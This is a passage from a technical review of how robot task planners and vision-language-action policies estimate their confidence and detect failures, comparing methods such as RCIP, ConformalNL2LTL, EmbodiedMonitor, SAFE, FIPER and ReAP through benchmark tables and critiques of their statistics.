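KnowNo adjusts only the cut-off, whereas RCIP also adjusts the temperature, which makes the scores more or less extreme. RCIP tries combinations of 2,000 cut-offs and five temperatures on 400 recorded scenarios and keeps those for which a statistical test shows that both limits hold, with 99% confidence overall. Sometimes no combination passes, so the user learns before deployment that this predictor can't be that accurate while asking for help that rarely, and has to relax one of the limits or find a better predictor.

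In tasks with several steps, the limit on questions is looser. One wrong action can put the robot in a situation that the recorded scenarios don't cover, so the limit on errors has to be added to the limit on questions. With limits of 15% on errors and 25% on questions, the robot could ask questions in 40% of tasks.

Lidard and colleagues compared RCIP with KnowNo on two simulated navigation tasks and two sorting tasks with real robot arms. In the hallway task, a robot car had to guess which of five narrow hallways an oncoming car would take. In the household task, a four-legged robot had to predict which object a person would fetch next.

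| Task | Target | Right plan, RCIP | Help, RCIP | Right plan, KnowNo | Help, KnowNo | Right plan, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways (simulated) | 85% | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% | 59% |
| Household (simulated) | 85% | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% | 61% |
| Sorting into three bins | 75% | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% | 58% |
| Two-armed sorting | 75% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% | 40% |

Help requests fell sharply in simulation but only modestly on the real arms, where the robot still asked for help in more than four out of five tasks. The two simulated tasks used predictors trained on 10,000 scenarios, while the three-bin task used GPT-4 with no special training, which may account for part of the difference. In the hallway task, a better predictor, right 68% of the time without help instead of 59%, cut RCIP's help rate from 27% to 4%, and its plans were still right 87% of the time.

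The household robot almost never asked for help, so it must have beaten the no-help robot by 25 points by choosing different actions. Changing the temperature can change which action the robot chooses when several objects are in the same room, because it changes how much several weak predictions for the kitchen count relative to one strong prediction for the supply closet. Lidard and colleagues credit the lower help rate to temperature and shared destinations together. If they are right, the gain comes from better use of the predictions, and a robot with only one object per room wouldn't get it.

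### Translating instructions into logic

Some planners need a formula for the whole task rather than a list of next steps to choose from. The formula is written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A conventional planner can then find a sequence of actions that provably satisfies it. The weak point is translating the instruction into the formula. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot told to go to a monument, take a picture and stay there. One misplaced parenthesis makes the formula require the robot to be at the monument from the beginning.

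The method builds the formula one piece at a time. It asks GPT-4o for the next piece ten times and uses the frequency of each answer as its score, which also works for models whose probabilities aren't available. If more than one piece passes the conformal cut-off, it asks a second model, DeepSeek V3, the same question and keeps only the pieces that pass for both. It asks the user only if more than one piece remains. As in KnowNo, calibration uses the lowest score that the right piece received anywhere in the formula, but here the minimum is taken across both models.

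For each target, the experiment had ten rounds with 200 calibration tasks and 20 test tasks, drawn from 1,000 delivery and transport instructions. It was repeated without the second model, and then with both models on unfamiliar kinds of task, such as relaying messages or answering a visitor's question. "Help" in the table is the share of formulas for which the user had to answer at least one question.

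| Target | Correct, two models | Help | Correct, one model | Help | Correct, unfamiliar tasks | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% | 84.5% | 6% |

Each target was tested on only about 200 translations, so the small misses at 95% and 97% could easily be due to chance. The second model removed most of the questions without visibly reducing accuracy, which stayed well above the 87.4% that Sundarsingh and colleagues got by always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer.

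The last two columns are more worrying. At the 99% target, the error rate on unfamiliar tasks was 15.5%, about twenty times the rate on familiar ones. But the share of formulas that needed help rose only from 4% to 6%, so the user would have had almost no warning. In most of these errors, the right piece was missing from the answers that passed for one or both models, and no cut-off calibrated on delivery tasks can detect an increase in such cases.

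Even on familiar tasks, whoever labelled the data decides what counts as correct. One instruction tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street while making a delivery, but it isn't clear whether the delivery may begin before the robot reaches the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose one reading and counted the other as an error. They point out that the assumption behind the guarantee would not hold for a user who reads such instructions differently.

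### Judging progress during the task

These methods all check whether the robot has understood the task. A planner working through a long task also has to judge how much of it is done, or it may move on before the glass is on the rack. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight multimodal models on this: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro.

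Each model controlled a simulated agent on the same 100 household tasks, from waving a hand to multi-step jobs such as mopping up a stain and then sitting down. In every round, it received one camera image, a written record of the visible objects and the history so far. Before acting, it reported which requirements of the task were met, whether the last action had brought progress, no change or a setback, and which requirements it expected to be met at the end. It also gave forecasts before the task and a final assessment afterwards, each with a confidence. The simulator tracked the true state of every object, so the researchers could check every report.

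The simulator also introduced faults without any error message, such as making the agent drop an object, stopping a movement halfway or turning the lights back on. The 800 runs averaged 0.92 faults each, and 49.1% had none.

As the tasks went on, the models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate, but their estimates of current progress got worse. Late in the tasks, all eight models overestimated progress, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that early progress is easy to judge because almost nothing is done yet, while later the model has to check what each new action achieved and whether earlier results still hold. Higher-tier models weren't reliably better, since Haiku was better than Sonnet both at the tasks and at judging them.

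The table gives the range across the eight models for each kind of report, with ECE in percentage points.

| Report | ECE | ECE after recalibration | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before starting | 14.4–55.2 | 7.3–13.4 | 72–87% |
| Current progress | 4.6–22.8 | 3.7–9.3 | 63–93% |
| Effect of the last action | 5.6–30.3 | 0.03–7.0 | 53–83% |
| Forecast during the task | 9.2–44.5 | 4.0–8.4 | 72–81% |
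| Assessment afterwards | 9.2–35.4 | 8.6–13.9 | 69–86% |

The models were generally overconfident, even after the task, when they only had to report what had been achieved. But their confidence was usually higher for correct reports than for wrong ones, so it can still be useful for deciding which reports to check.

Judging the last action was the hardest. Models often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed. In one run, a model tasked with washing and then eating bread picked up an aubergine and reported progress with 99% confidence, then ate it and reported progress again with 96%. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 71.3% of GPT-6 Luna's false progress reports. GPT-6.1 Terra's most common error was to report progress when the action involved the right object but fell short of what the task required. The models also missed setbacks. When a fault made the agent drop a mop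 it had just picked up, DeepSeek reported no change with 99% confidence.

These mistakes affected the later forecasts. From one report to the next, the models left their forecast of the final result unchanged 87.5% of the time, and nine out of ten of those unchanged forecasts were for complete success. On average, all eight models became more confident in an unchanged forecast after reporting progress. This happened even when the progress was false, though the increase was smaller. When a model reported false progress and revised its forecast, the predicted share of completed requirements rose by an average of 30.6 points, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points. So if the planner at the counter wrongly reports that the glass is on the rack, its next forecast depends partly on that mistake and can't serve as an independent check on it.

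Yang and colleagues then recalibrated the confidences with a form of Platt scaling. They fitted its two constants separately for each model and kind of report, and tested the result on held-out tasks. ECE fell in every case. For assessments made afterwards, it was still between 8.6 and 13.9 points, but each model made only about 100 of these, so part of that error is probably noise.

After recalibration, Gemini's confidence about the last action had the best ECE in the table, 0.03 points, but its AUROC was only 53%, so it was barely useful for separating correct reports from wrong ones. The ECE was low because the confidence values were so nearly constant that they all fell into a single bin, and their average matched the model's accuracy. The constant 0.65 in the earlier example with 200 rollouts had much the same problem.

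The simulator caused a fault in about half of the runs. A real kitchen will have a different fault rate, so an engineer would have to refit the two constants there. Yang and colleagues recommend using recalibrated confidence to decide when to check again or call a person. They also recommend having the robot verify each requirement against what it currently sees, including requirements it has already met.

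### Correct plans and safe execution

KnowNo scores a step on the assumption that it is feasible. If the drying rack is already full and the text description doesn't mention it, the score can stay at 0.9 even though the step is impossible. The forecasts in *EmbodiedMonitor* predict whether the requirements will be met at the end, so they depend on both feasibility and faults that haven't happened yet. The two signals therefore need separate thresholds.

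The physical experiments show that a plan's score leaves out failures in carrying the plan out. In KnowNo's kitchen trials, 87% of plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of tasks, so about one in eight correct plans failed in execution. The 85% target for whole tasks assumed that the arm would always succeed, and the real robot missed it by nine points. In RCIP's two-armed sorting, the plan was right in 75% of tests, and 67% of the 30 scenarios run on the physical arms succeeded. Asking a person more questions wouldn't have closed either gap, because telling the robot which bin to use doesn't improve its grip.

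A robot can also complete its task unsafely, for example by knocking someone's wrist before putting the carrot in the right bin. In the three-bin experiment, Lidard and colleagues kept the person and the arm in separate workspaces, which protected the person whether or not the planner's confidence was calibrated. A person working beside an arm at a shared kitchen counter wouldn't have that protection.

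## Experiments on action policies: confidence that the task will succeed

A robot can choose the right rack and still fail to get the glass there. A prediction of whether the arm will succeed has to come from the policy, and the easiest source is the probabilities a VLA already computes when it chooses a movement.

### From action tokens to a confidence

OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, describes each movement with seven tokens: three for the gripper's change of position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. Each token can take 256 values, and Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the seven winning values:

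c_t = (1/7) Σ_d max_k p_t,d(k),

where d runs over the tokens and k over the 256 values. If the winning probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for position, 0.9 for each rotation and 1.0 for the gripper, the confidence is 0.87.

This number can stay high while a task fails, as in the slipping glass example, but it can also be low for reasons unrelated to success. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which demonstrators open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm travels. A policy that copies them perfectly gives each option a probability of 50%, although the choice has no effect on success. Zollo and Zemel measured how well the number predicts success in practice.

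### Calibration before the first movement

The study, first posted in July 2025 and since revised, uses LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm follows written instructions. Three of its suites vary the layout, the objects or the goal, and a fourth, LIBERO-10, has longer tasks. Each suite has ten tasks with 50 starting positions each, which makes 500 rollouts per suite. The study tests four VLAs on all four suites and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three, for 22 combinations of model and suite. The table shows the uncompressed models' success rates and the ECE of their confidence before the first movement.

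| Suite | OpenVLA | MolmoAct | UniVLA | NORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83%, 0.088 | 86%, 0.113 | 97%, 0.162 | 89%, 0.099 |
| Object | 88%, 0.060 | 94%, 0.046 | 96%, 0.082 | 96%, 0.210 |
| Goal | 76%, 0.151 | 85%, 0.129 | 96%, 0.116 | 88%, 0.065 |
| LIBERO-10 | 53%, 0.381 | 77%, 0.175 | 93%, 0.134 | 67%, 0.184 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration error falls as success rises. UniVLA and NORA show no clear trend, and NORA is worst calibrated on the suite where it succeeds most often. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the models differ because OpenVLA's and MolmoAct's tokens directly represent movements, while UniVLA and NORA use compressed codes, but they didn't test this explanation. UniVLA's success rates also differ by only four points across suites, so a trend would be hard to detect.

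Calibration also depends on how token probabilities are combined into one confidence score. Across all four models, the mean gave an ECE of 0.137 and the lowest token probability gave 0.270. But the lowest probability was better than the mean for MolmoAct (0.083 against 0.116), and the highest was better than the mean for UniVLA (0.049 against 0.123). An engineer can't safely assume that the best rule for one VLA will suit another.

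The Brier scores are more discouraging, because the raw confidence was a worse probability estimate than a constant equal to the suite's success rate in all 22 combinations, though sometimes by less than 0.003. For a success rate s, the constant has a Brier score of s(1 − s). For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 this is 0.249, while the model's own confidence scored 0.398. The constant has an advantage because it is set using the suite's actual success rate, and the raw confidence might still rank rollouts usefully.

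### Confidence during the task

A robot can often gather more information before it does anything risky. Zollo and Zemel tracked OpenVLA's confidence during rollouts in three suites, using both the full model and the 8-bit version. Calibration improved sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or fell back towards its starting level. The gap in confidence between successful and failed rollouts was also widest around the middle. UniVLA showed a similar rise and fall.

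The late decline occurs because the number measures confidence in the current action rather than in the success of the task. Once the glass has broken, the probability of success is zero, but the policy may still assign 90% confidence to how it lowers its empty gripper. Averaging all the readings so far separated failures from successes better, which improved the Brier score, but the failures kept high confidence values, which made ECE worse.

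"Halfway" here means half of the rollout's eventual length, which is unknown until the rollout ends. A monitor running during the task would have to estimate progress, and the multimodal models that Yang and colleagues tested overestimated it late in their tasks.

Averaging can also hide a brief rise in uncertainty. If a policy's uncertainty is 1 for most of a 300-step rollout but 3 for the 15 steps in which the rim catches on a wire, the average is still only 1.1. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the averaging trap in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*. They measured OpenVLA's uncertainty as entropy and found that its average over the rollout predicted failure well on the Spatial suite (AUROC 0.845) but not on LIBERO-10 (0.468, slightly worse than chance). Using the highest average over any 70 consecutive steps instead raised the LIBERO-10 figure to 0.699. Also tuning the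 weights given to each token and to moments when the arm reverses direction raised it to 0.838. Settings tuned only on Spatial gave 0.715 on LIBERO-10, which is probably closer to what an engineer would get on a new set of tasks.

Some of this gain may come from differences in rollout length. LIBERO ends a rollout when the task succeeds, so failed rollouts run to the time limit and their maximum is taken over more windows. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing rollouts only up to the length of the shortest one for each task.

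### Rephrasing the instruction and scaling each dimension

The wording of an instruction can change a VLA's confidence, so Zollo and Zemel's first remedy averages the VLA's confidence across 20 paraphrases of each instruction, written by GPT-4o-mini. The robot still acts on the original instruction.

| Model and suite | ECE before | ECE after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | −40% |
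| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | −40% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | −24% |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | −7% |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | −3% |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | +1% |

OpenVLA's Brier scores improved by only 3–4%, so the averaging mostly brought confidence closer to the overall success rate and did little to identify which rollouts would fail. *VLAConf* found the same pattern when it tested the method, with Platt scaling added, on OpenVLA-OFT during execution. Averaging over paraphrases gave the lowest ECE of any method (0.028), but a worse Brier score than VLAConf's own signal (0.165 against 0.107). It also took 713 milliseconds per reading, compared with 65 for the plain token average. Zollo and Zemel expect running the paraphrases in parallel to remove most of the delay.

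Much of the confidence averaged across paraphrases is for movements the robot never makes, even if most of them differ only slightly from the ones it does make. When the instruction was paraphrased, OpenVLA's first movement matched the original in all six position and rotation tokens only 10% to 43% of the time, depending on the suite.

The second remedy, action-wise Platt scaling, fits a separate pair of constants for each of the seven dimensions and then averages the corrected values. Zollo and Zemel tried it on OpenVLA and MolmoAct because these models' tokens correspond to particular dimensions. They found ECE could differ by a factor of two between dimensions, though no dimension was always the worst. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 100 rollouts for fitting and 400 for testing, separate scaling consistently gave a lower ECE than a single correction, by almost 20% in some cases.

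### Learning from successes and failures

Both remedies start by averaging token probabilities, whereas Francis-Meretzki and colleagues train a small network to predict success from the whole sequence. Training moves each step's prediction towards the next step's, and the last step's towards the actual result. They prove that the prediction with the lowest expected Brier score is the policy's value function, the expected future reward that reinforcement learning researchers have long estimated with this kind of training. The table compares the network with the plain average on tasks absent from the network's training.

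| Policy and rollouts | Average: Brier, AUROC | Network: Brier, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.364, 0.48 | 0.197, 0.73 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.282, 0.48 | 0.192, 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.294, 0.48 | 0.228, 0.57 |

So the token probabilities contain information about failure that the plain average loses. The Franka result is weak, though. Half of the rollouts in that dataset succeeded, so always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

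*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) changes the policy itself by training OpenVLA on paired moments from successful and failed rollouts of the same task until its confidence is at least 0.2 higher in the successful one. On 100 held-out LIBERO-10 starts, AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.73, but the average number of successes fell from 58 to 55, which could be chance. A linear detector on the unchanged policy's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.64, and Godwin couldn't rule out chance as the reason it scored lower. The detector seems better to try first because it can't make the robot worse at its task.

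### Policies without token probabilities

Many newer policies use diffusion or flow matching, which refine random numbers into a smooth movement, often in about ten steps. At each step, a flow-matching network outputs a velocity, meaning the direction and speed at which the numbers should change.

One could generate several movements and measure how much they vary. But two equally good ways around the tap would then look like doubt. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* instead looks for ignorance that more training data could remove, known as epistemic uncertainty. It fine-tunes two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders and measures how far their velocities u₁ and u₂ disagree:

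∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds.

Here s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement), so disagreement near the end counts most. Under some regularity conditions, this quantity equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If both copies have learned both ways around the tap, the divergence is small.

Across three policies, the rank correlation between this disagreement and failure on LIBERO's long tasks was between 0.44 and 0.71. For the variation among generated movements, it was between −0.29 and 0.31. The paper calls this result calibration, but a rank correlation measures how well a signal orders tasks by difficulty for the policy, not whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time. When used as a failure alarm on a real arm, the two copies had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on successes and on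 failures) of 73% and added 89 milliseconds per decision. Four copies reached 78% and added 251 milliseconds.

Training a second copy of a large policy takes a lot of compute. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates uncertainty from a single trained policy, based on how much its output would change under other last-layer weights that fit the training data about equally well. The paper proves that an earlier method of this kind, BayesDiff, is seriously flawed because its uncertainty estimate shrinks towards zero as the number of refinement steps T grows.

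BayesDiff underestimates the variance because it in effect draws new weights at every step. Each of the T steps contributes an error of about 1/T. With new weights each time, the errors are independent, and their variances add up to T × (1/T)² = 1/T. A real policy keeps the same weights throughout, so its errors all go in the same direction and add up to T × 1/T = 1, however many steps there are. In simulated tests, BayesDiff recovered 6% to 23% of the true variance, and the corrected method came within 0.2% of it.

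Speed is the remaining problem. The more accurate version of the corrected method took 1.85 seconds per decision with π0.5, a widely used flow-matching VLA, and all the single-policy methods in the comparison took at least half a second. These signals could help the robot decide whether to start a task, but they are too slow to protect a hand reaching across the counter.

None of these uncertainties is a probability of success, but VLAConf provides one. The table shows its results for π0.5 on three LIBERO suites.

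| Signal | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression on internal features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.73 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.88 |

A constant again has the best ECE but can't identify any failures. VLAConf's advantage may come partly from timing, since its score also depends on how many steps have passed. If the comparison uses each rollout's halfway point, a failure that will run to the time limit has taken more steps by that point than a typical success.

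### Signals in the motion itself

Engineers can also try to predict failure from the commands a policy sends, without looking inside its network. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) tested this in 450 simulated episodes with three policies. VQ-BeT chooses among discrete movement codes, Diffusion Policy refines noise, and ACT outputs continuous movements in batches. The first two pushed a T-shaped block into place, and ACT passed a cube between two arms. None of the three takes written instructions, so they aren't VLAs in the usual sense, despite the paper's title. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure.

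| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the commands change direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Number of speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

When VQ-BeT performs poorly, jumps between discrete codes make its motion jerky. The diffusion process in Diffusion Policy smooths out such jumps, and that policy tended to fail by stalling. Its successful episodes had slightly more speed violations than its failed ones, apparently because confident movements are larger. A speed limit is still useful because it reduces the harm from a collision, but the number of violations is a poor predictor of task success.

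Gupta calls direction reversals a universal predictor, but three policies and two tasks are too few to support that claim. ACT did a different task from the other two policies, so its results can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the task. The AUROCs come from only 50 episodes with the cube and at most 100 block-pushing episodes per policy. They also cover whole episodes, and a robot that has already failed may go back and forth until time runs out. Tang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the claim. When they tuned OpenVLA's settings automatically, uncertainty during reversals received less weight than uncertainty during steady motion in two of the four suites.

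### Too few real rollouts

Most of this evidence comes from simulation, without worn motors, wet glasses or people reaching across the counter. Zollo and Zemel tested models on the same suites they had been fine-tuned for, and we don't know how their numbers would change in an unfamiliar kitchen. Repeating their 22 combinations on a real arm would take 11,000 rollouts, or about 183 hours at one rollout per minute.

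*VLAConf* includes 151 rollouts on a real Franka arm. For comparison, the last column gives the Brier score from always predicting each task's success rate.

| Task | Successes | ECE | Brier score | Constant's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

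The constant does better on every task, although it benefits from hindsight. On this evidence, VLAConf's strong results in simulation haven't yet carried over to individual attempts on a real robot.

The ECE values are hard to interpret. If a signal correctly reported 50% for every towel and the rollouts were split into bins of five, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.19, more than the 0.158 measured. An engineer would need about 640 rollouts with the same task, policy and kitchen to reduce the standard error in each of ten bins to five percentage points at an 80% success rate.

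## Experiments on failure monitors: scores, thresholds and alarm times

A confidence signal can rank attempts well but drop too late to prevent damage, for example after a glass has hit the floor. A failure monitor has to raise an alarm early enough for someone to act, without stopping too many attempts that would have succeeded. The five monitors described here all compare a score with a threshold based on successful rollouts, and differ mainly in what the score measures.

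### Scores learned from successes alone

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a failure monitor that combines two checks. The policy plans several movements ahead and replans before finishing them, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel samples a batch of plans each time, measures how much the overlapping parts differ, and adds up the differences over the rollout. If the arm keeps switching between the left and right side of the tap, the total climbs quickly. But a policy can fail with consistent plans, for instance by holding the glass still, so Sentinel also sends the video so far to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot will finish in time. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled arm but too slow for a slipping glass. Together, the two checks caught over 97% of failures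 in simulated and real tasks.

The consistency score did less well in later tests. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the score's alarms usually came after an average successful rollout would have finished. The score also took 1.45 seconds per step to compute, because it needed 256 sampled plans.

Xu and colleagues' own system, FAIL-Detect, measures how far each observation is from familiar ones. Its best score comes from a network trained on successful demonstrations to convert each observation into what looks like random noise. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce an unusually long noise vector, and the score is the vector's squared length. Computing it takes about 0.04 seconds. When they picked the best of their scores for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed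 robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which raises an alarm only when a policy's observations are unfamiliar and its actions are also uncertain. It requires both because a policy may succeed in an unfamiliar scene, such as one with a glass it has never seen. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples a batch of movements, sorts the predicted positions into grid cells, and computes their entropy. If half the samples pass in one cell to the left of the tap and half in one cell to the right, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the two routes are. Samples scattered evenly over 16 cells give 4 bits.

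FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps. Römer and colleagues found that summing over the whole rollout, as Sentinel does, identifies failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer. Across three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for FAIL-Detect's score and 0.68 for Sentinel's consistency score. On the two real tasks, it reached 0.85 for folding a rope into a pretzel and 0.96 for pushing a chair, but each task had only 20 test rollouts.

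### SAFE: a classifier on the policy's internal features

*SAFE* (2025) also learns from failures. It works as follows:

1. Run the VLA on several tasks and label each rollout as a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark when a failure began.
2. At each step, take the features from the VLA's last internal layer and combine them into one vector.
3. Train a small network to convert each vector into a number between 0 and 1, with a target of 1 at every step of a failed rollout and 0 at every step of a successful one.
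4. During a new rollout, add up these numbers. The running total is the score.
5. Use successful rollouts left out of training to set a threshold that varies with time.
6. Raise an alarm the first time the total exceeds the threshold.

If the network outputs 0.2 at each of the first 50 steps, the score is 10, so it isn't a probability. A second version uses a network with memory, and its score stays between 0 and 1.

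SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, it had an AUROC of 0.73 on tasks used in training, compared with 0.44 for average token probability. Like the paper by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, *SAFE* cuts the rollouts of each task to the same length, so a monitor can't score well just by counting steps.

The labels in step 3 are crude because each one covers a whole rollout. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* gives the example of a robot that grasps a carrot correctly but then fails to place it in a bowl. Labelling that rollout as a failure trains the network to treat the correct grasp as a failure too.

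### ReAP: the predicted consequences of the next action

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, use different labels and add a prediction of what the next movements will lead to:

1. Label each rollout by its outcome. Every frame of a success gets a target of 0. Frame t of a failure gets t/(T − 1), where T is the number of frames, so the target rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.
2. Train a detector on the camera images. It compresses each scene into a short vector and converts that vector into a risk score between 0 and 1.
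3. Freeze the detector and train a predictor. From the current scene and the movements the policy proposes, it predicts what the detector's vector will be after those movements. The detector's final layer converts the predicted vector into a second risk score.
4. Set a time-varying threshold for each score, using successful rollouts that played no part in training.
5. Raise an alarm when either score reaches its threshold.

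Although both scores lie between 0 and 1, neither is a probability of failure. With these targets, the ideal score for a scene is

P(failure | scene) × E[t/(T − 1) | scene, failure].

If the glass breaks a fifth of the way through a rollout, failure is certain, but the target at that moment is only 0.2. If a scene halfway through leads to failure half the time, the ideal score is 0.25. Training also weights failures and successes differently to correct for their unequal numbers, which shifts the score further. An engineer therefore can't use the score as p in the rule for deciding when to intervene.

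### Measuring accuracy and alarm time together

Balanced accuracy ignores timing, so a monitor can score perfectly by raising its alarms only at the last frame. Researchers therefore also report the normalized detection time, the fraction of a failed rollout that has passed when the first alarm sounds. *SAFE* counts a missed failure as 1, as do Liu and colleagues, while Römer and colleagues leave missed failures out. A monitor that catches one failure in ten, always at the first step, would have an average detection time of 0.9 under the first definition and a perfect 0 under the second.

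Römer and colleagues proposed a measure that combines accuracy and timing. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, it is

½ × [(1/N_fail) Σ (1 − tᵢ/Tᵢ) + share of successes with no alarm],

where N_fail is the number of failures, the sum runs over the failures that the monitor catches, and tᵢ/Tᵢ is the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the rollout. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that stops every rollout immediately, so a useful monitor should score well above that.

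The table compares FIPER and ReAP on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10, using 75 failed and 75 successful test rollouts. All figures are averages over five false-alarm targets from 5% to 25%, and some were calculated from the published averages.

| Measure | FIPER | ReAP |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, out of 75 | 51 | 61 |
| Successes flagged, out of 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Alarm time, caught failures only | 0.73 | 0.17 |
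| Detection time, missed failures counted as 1 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Time-weighted accuracy | 0.56 | 0.70 |

On the time-weighted measure, FIPER scores 0.19 for failures and 0.93 for successes, an average of 0.56. ReAP scores 0.67 and 0.73, an average of 0.70.

If a failed attempt lasts 30 seconds, ReAP's typical alarm comes after about 5 seconds and FIPER's after about 22. ReAP is the better choice if the response takes time and false stops do little harm. But half of these rollouts failed, and in a kitchen where only 2% fail, ReAP would cause nearly 80 extra false stops for each extra failure it caught. The comparison is also a little unfair to FIPER because it needs a batch of sampled movements. OpenVLA normally produces only one, so Liu and colleagues had to generate the others artificially.

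### Results across policies and on real robots

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other policies: π0 on LIBERO-10, and π0.5 and Fast-WAM on eight tasks each from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Each cell gives balanced accuracy, then time-weighted accuracy.

| Monitor | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's consistency score | not applicable | 0.578, 0.490 | 0.554, 0.507 | 0.506, 0.487 |
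| FAIL-Detect's best score | 0.531, 0.475 | 0.862, 0.714 | 0.775, 0.645 | 0.561, 0.545 |
| FIPER | 0.808, 0.559 | 0.866, 0.683 | 0.815, 0.645 | 0.597, 0.541 |
| SAFE, running total | 0.687, 0.622 | 0.869, 0.758 | 0.668, 0.589 | 0.559, 0.551 |
| ReAP | 0.770, 0.701 | 0.865, 0.780 | 0.785, 0.701 | 0.779, 0.651 |

ReAP has the best time-weighted accuracy for all four policies, but the best balanced accuracy only for Fast-WAM. Its advantage is mostly in timing.

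Looking ahead adds less than the paper's emphasis suggests. On OpenVLA, the detector alone had a time-weighted accuracy of 0.671, the predictor alone 0.683, and the two together 0.701. The predictor predicted only one control step ahead in that test, so its early alarms can't come from predicting far into the future. On π0, accuracy was between 0.736 and 0.755 for predictions 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 steps ahead. The predictor does use the proposed movements, though, since its accuracy on OpenVLA fell to 0.618 when Liu and colleagues replaced them with movements from another rollout of the same task.

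The rising labels made a bigger difference. When Liu and colleagues instead trained the detector with a target of 1 for every frame of a failure, its time-weighted accuracy fell from 0.671 to 0.465 and its detection time rose from 0.45 to 0.95. They also used the rising labels to train the SAFE monitor in the table. With its original labels, SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 0.797 on OpenVLA, better than ReAP's, but a detection time of 0.93.

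Liu and colleagues ran 40 rollouts of each of three tasks on a real two-armed robot running π0.5. The table cells again show balanced accuracy and time-weighted accuracy.

| Monitor | Fold cloth | Stack plates | Pick cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's best score | 0.650, 0.541 | 0.893, 0.754 | 0.632, 0.547 |
| FIPER | 0.513, 0.508 | 0.759, 0.671 | 0.800, 0.668 |
| SAFE, running total | 0.688, 0.624 | 0.892, 0.801 | 0.681, 0.572 |
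| ReAP | 0.713, 0.603 | 0.900, 0.818 | 0.800, 0.718 |

The policy stacked plates successfully in 75% of rollouts, so only about 10 of the 40 would have failed. Missing one failure would change balanced accuracy by five percentage points, so the small differences between ReAP, SAFE and FAIL-Detect on that task are not meaningful. ReAP's lead over SAFE at picking cubes is more convincing.

ReAP is also fast enough to run continuously. Its detector takes 10 milliseconds and doesn't have to wait for the policy, while its predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67. FIPER takes 225 milliseconds, including the policy's computation, because it samples many movements.

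### Alarms before and after the failure begins

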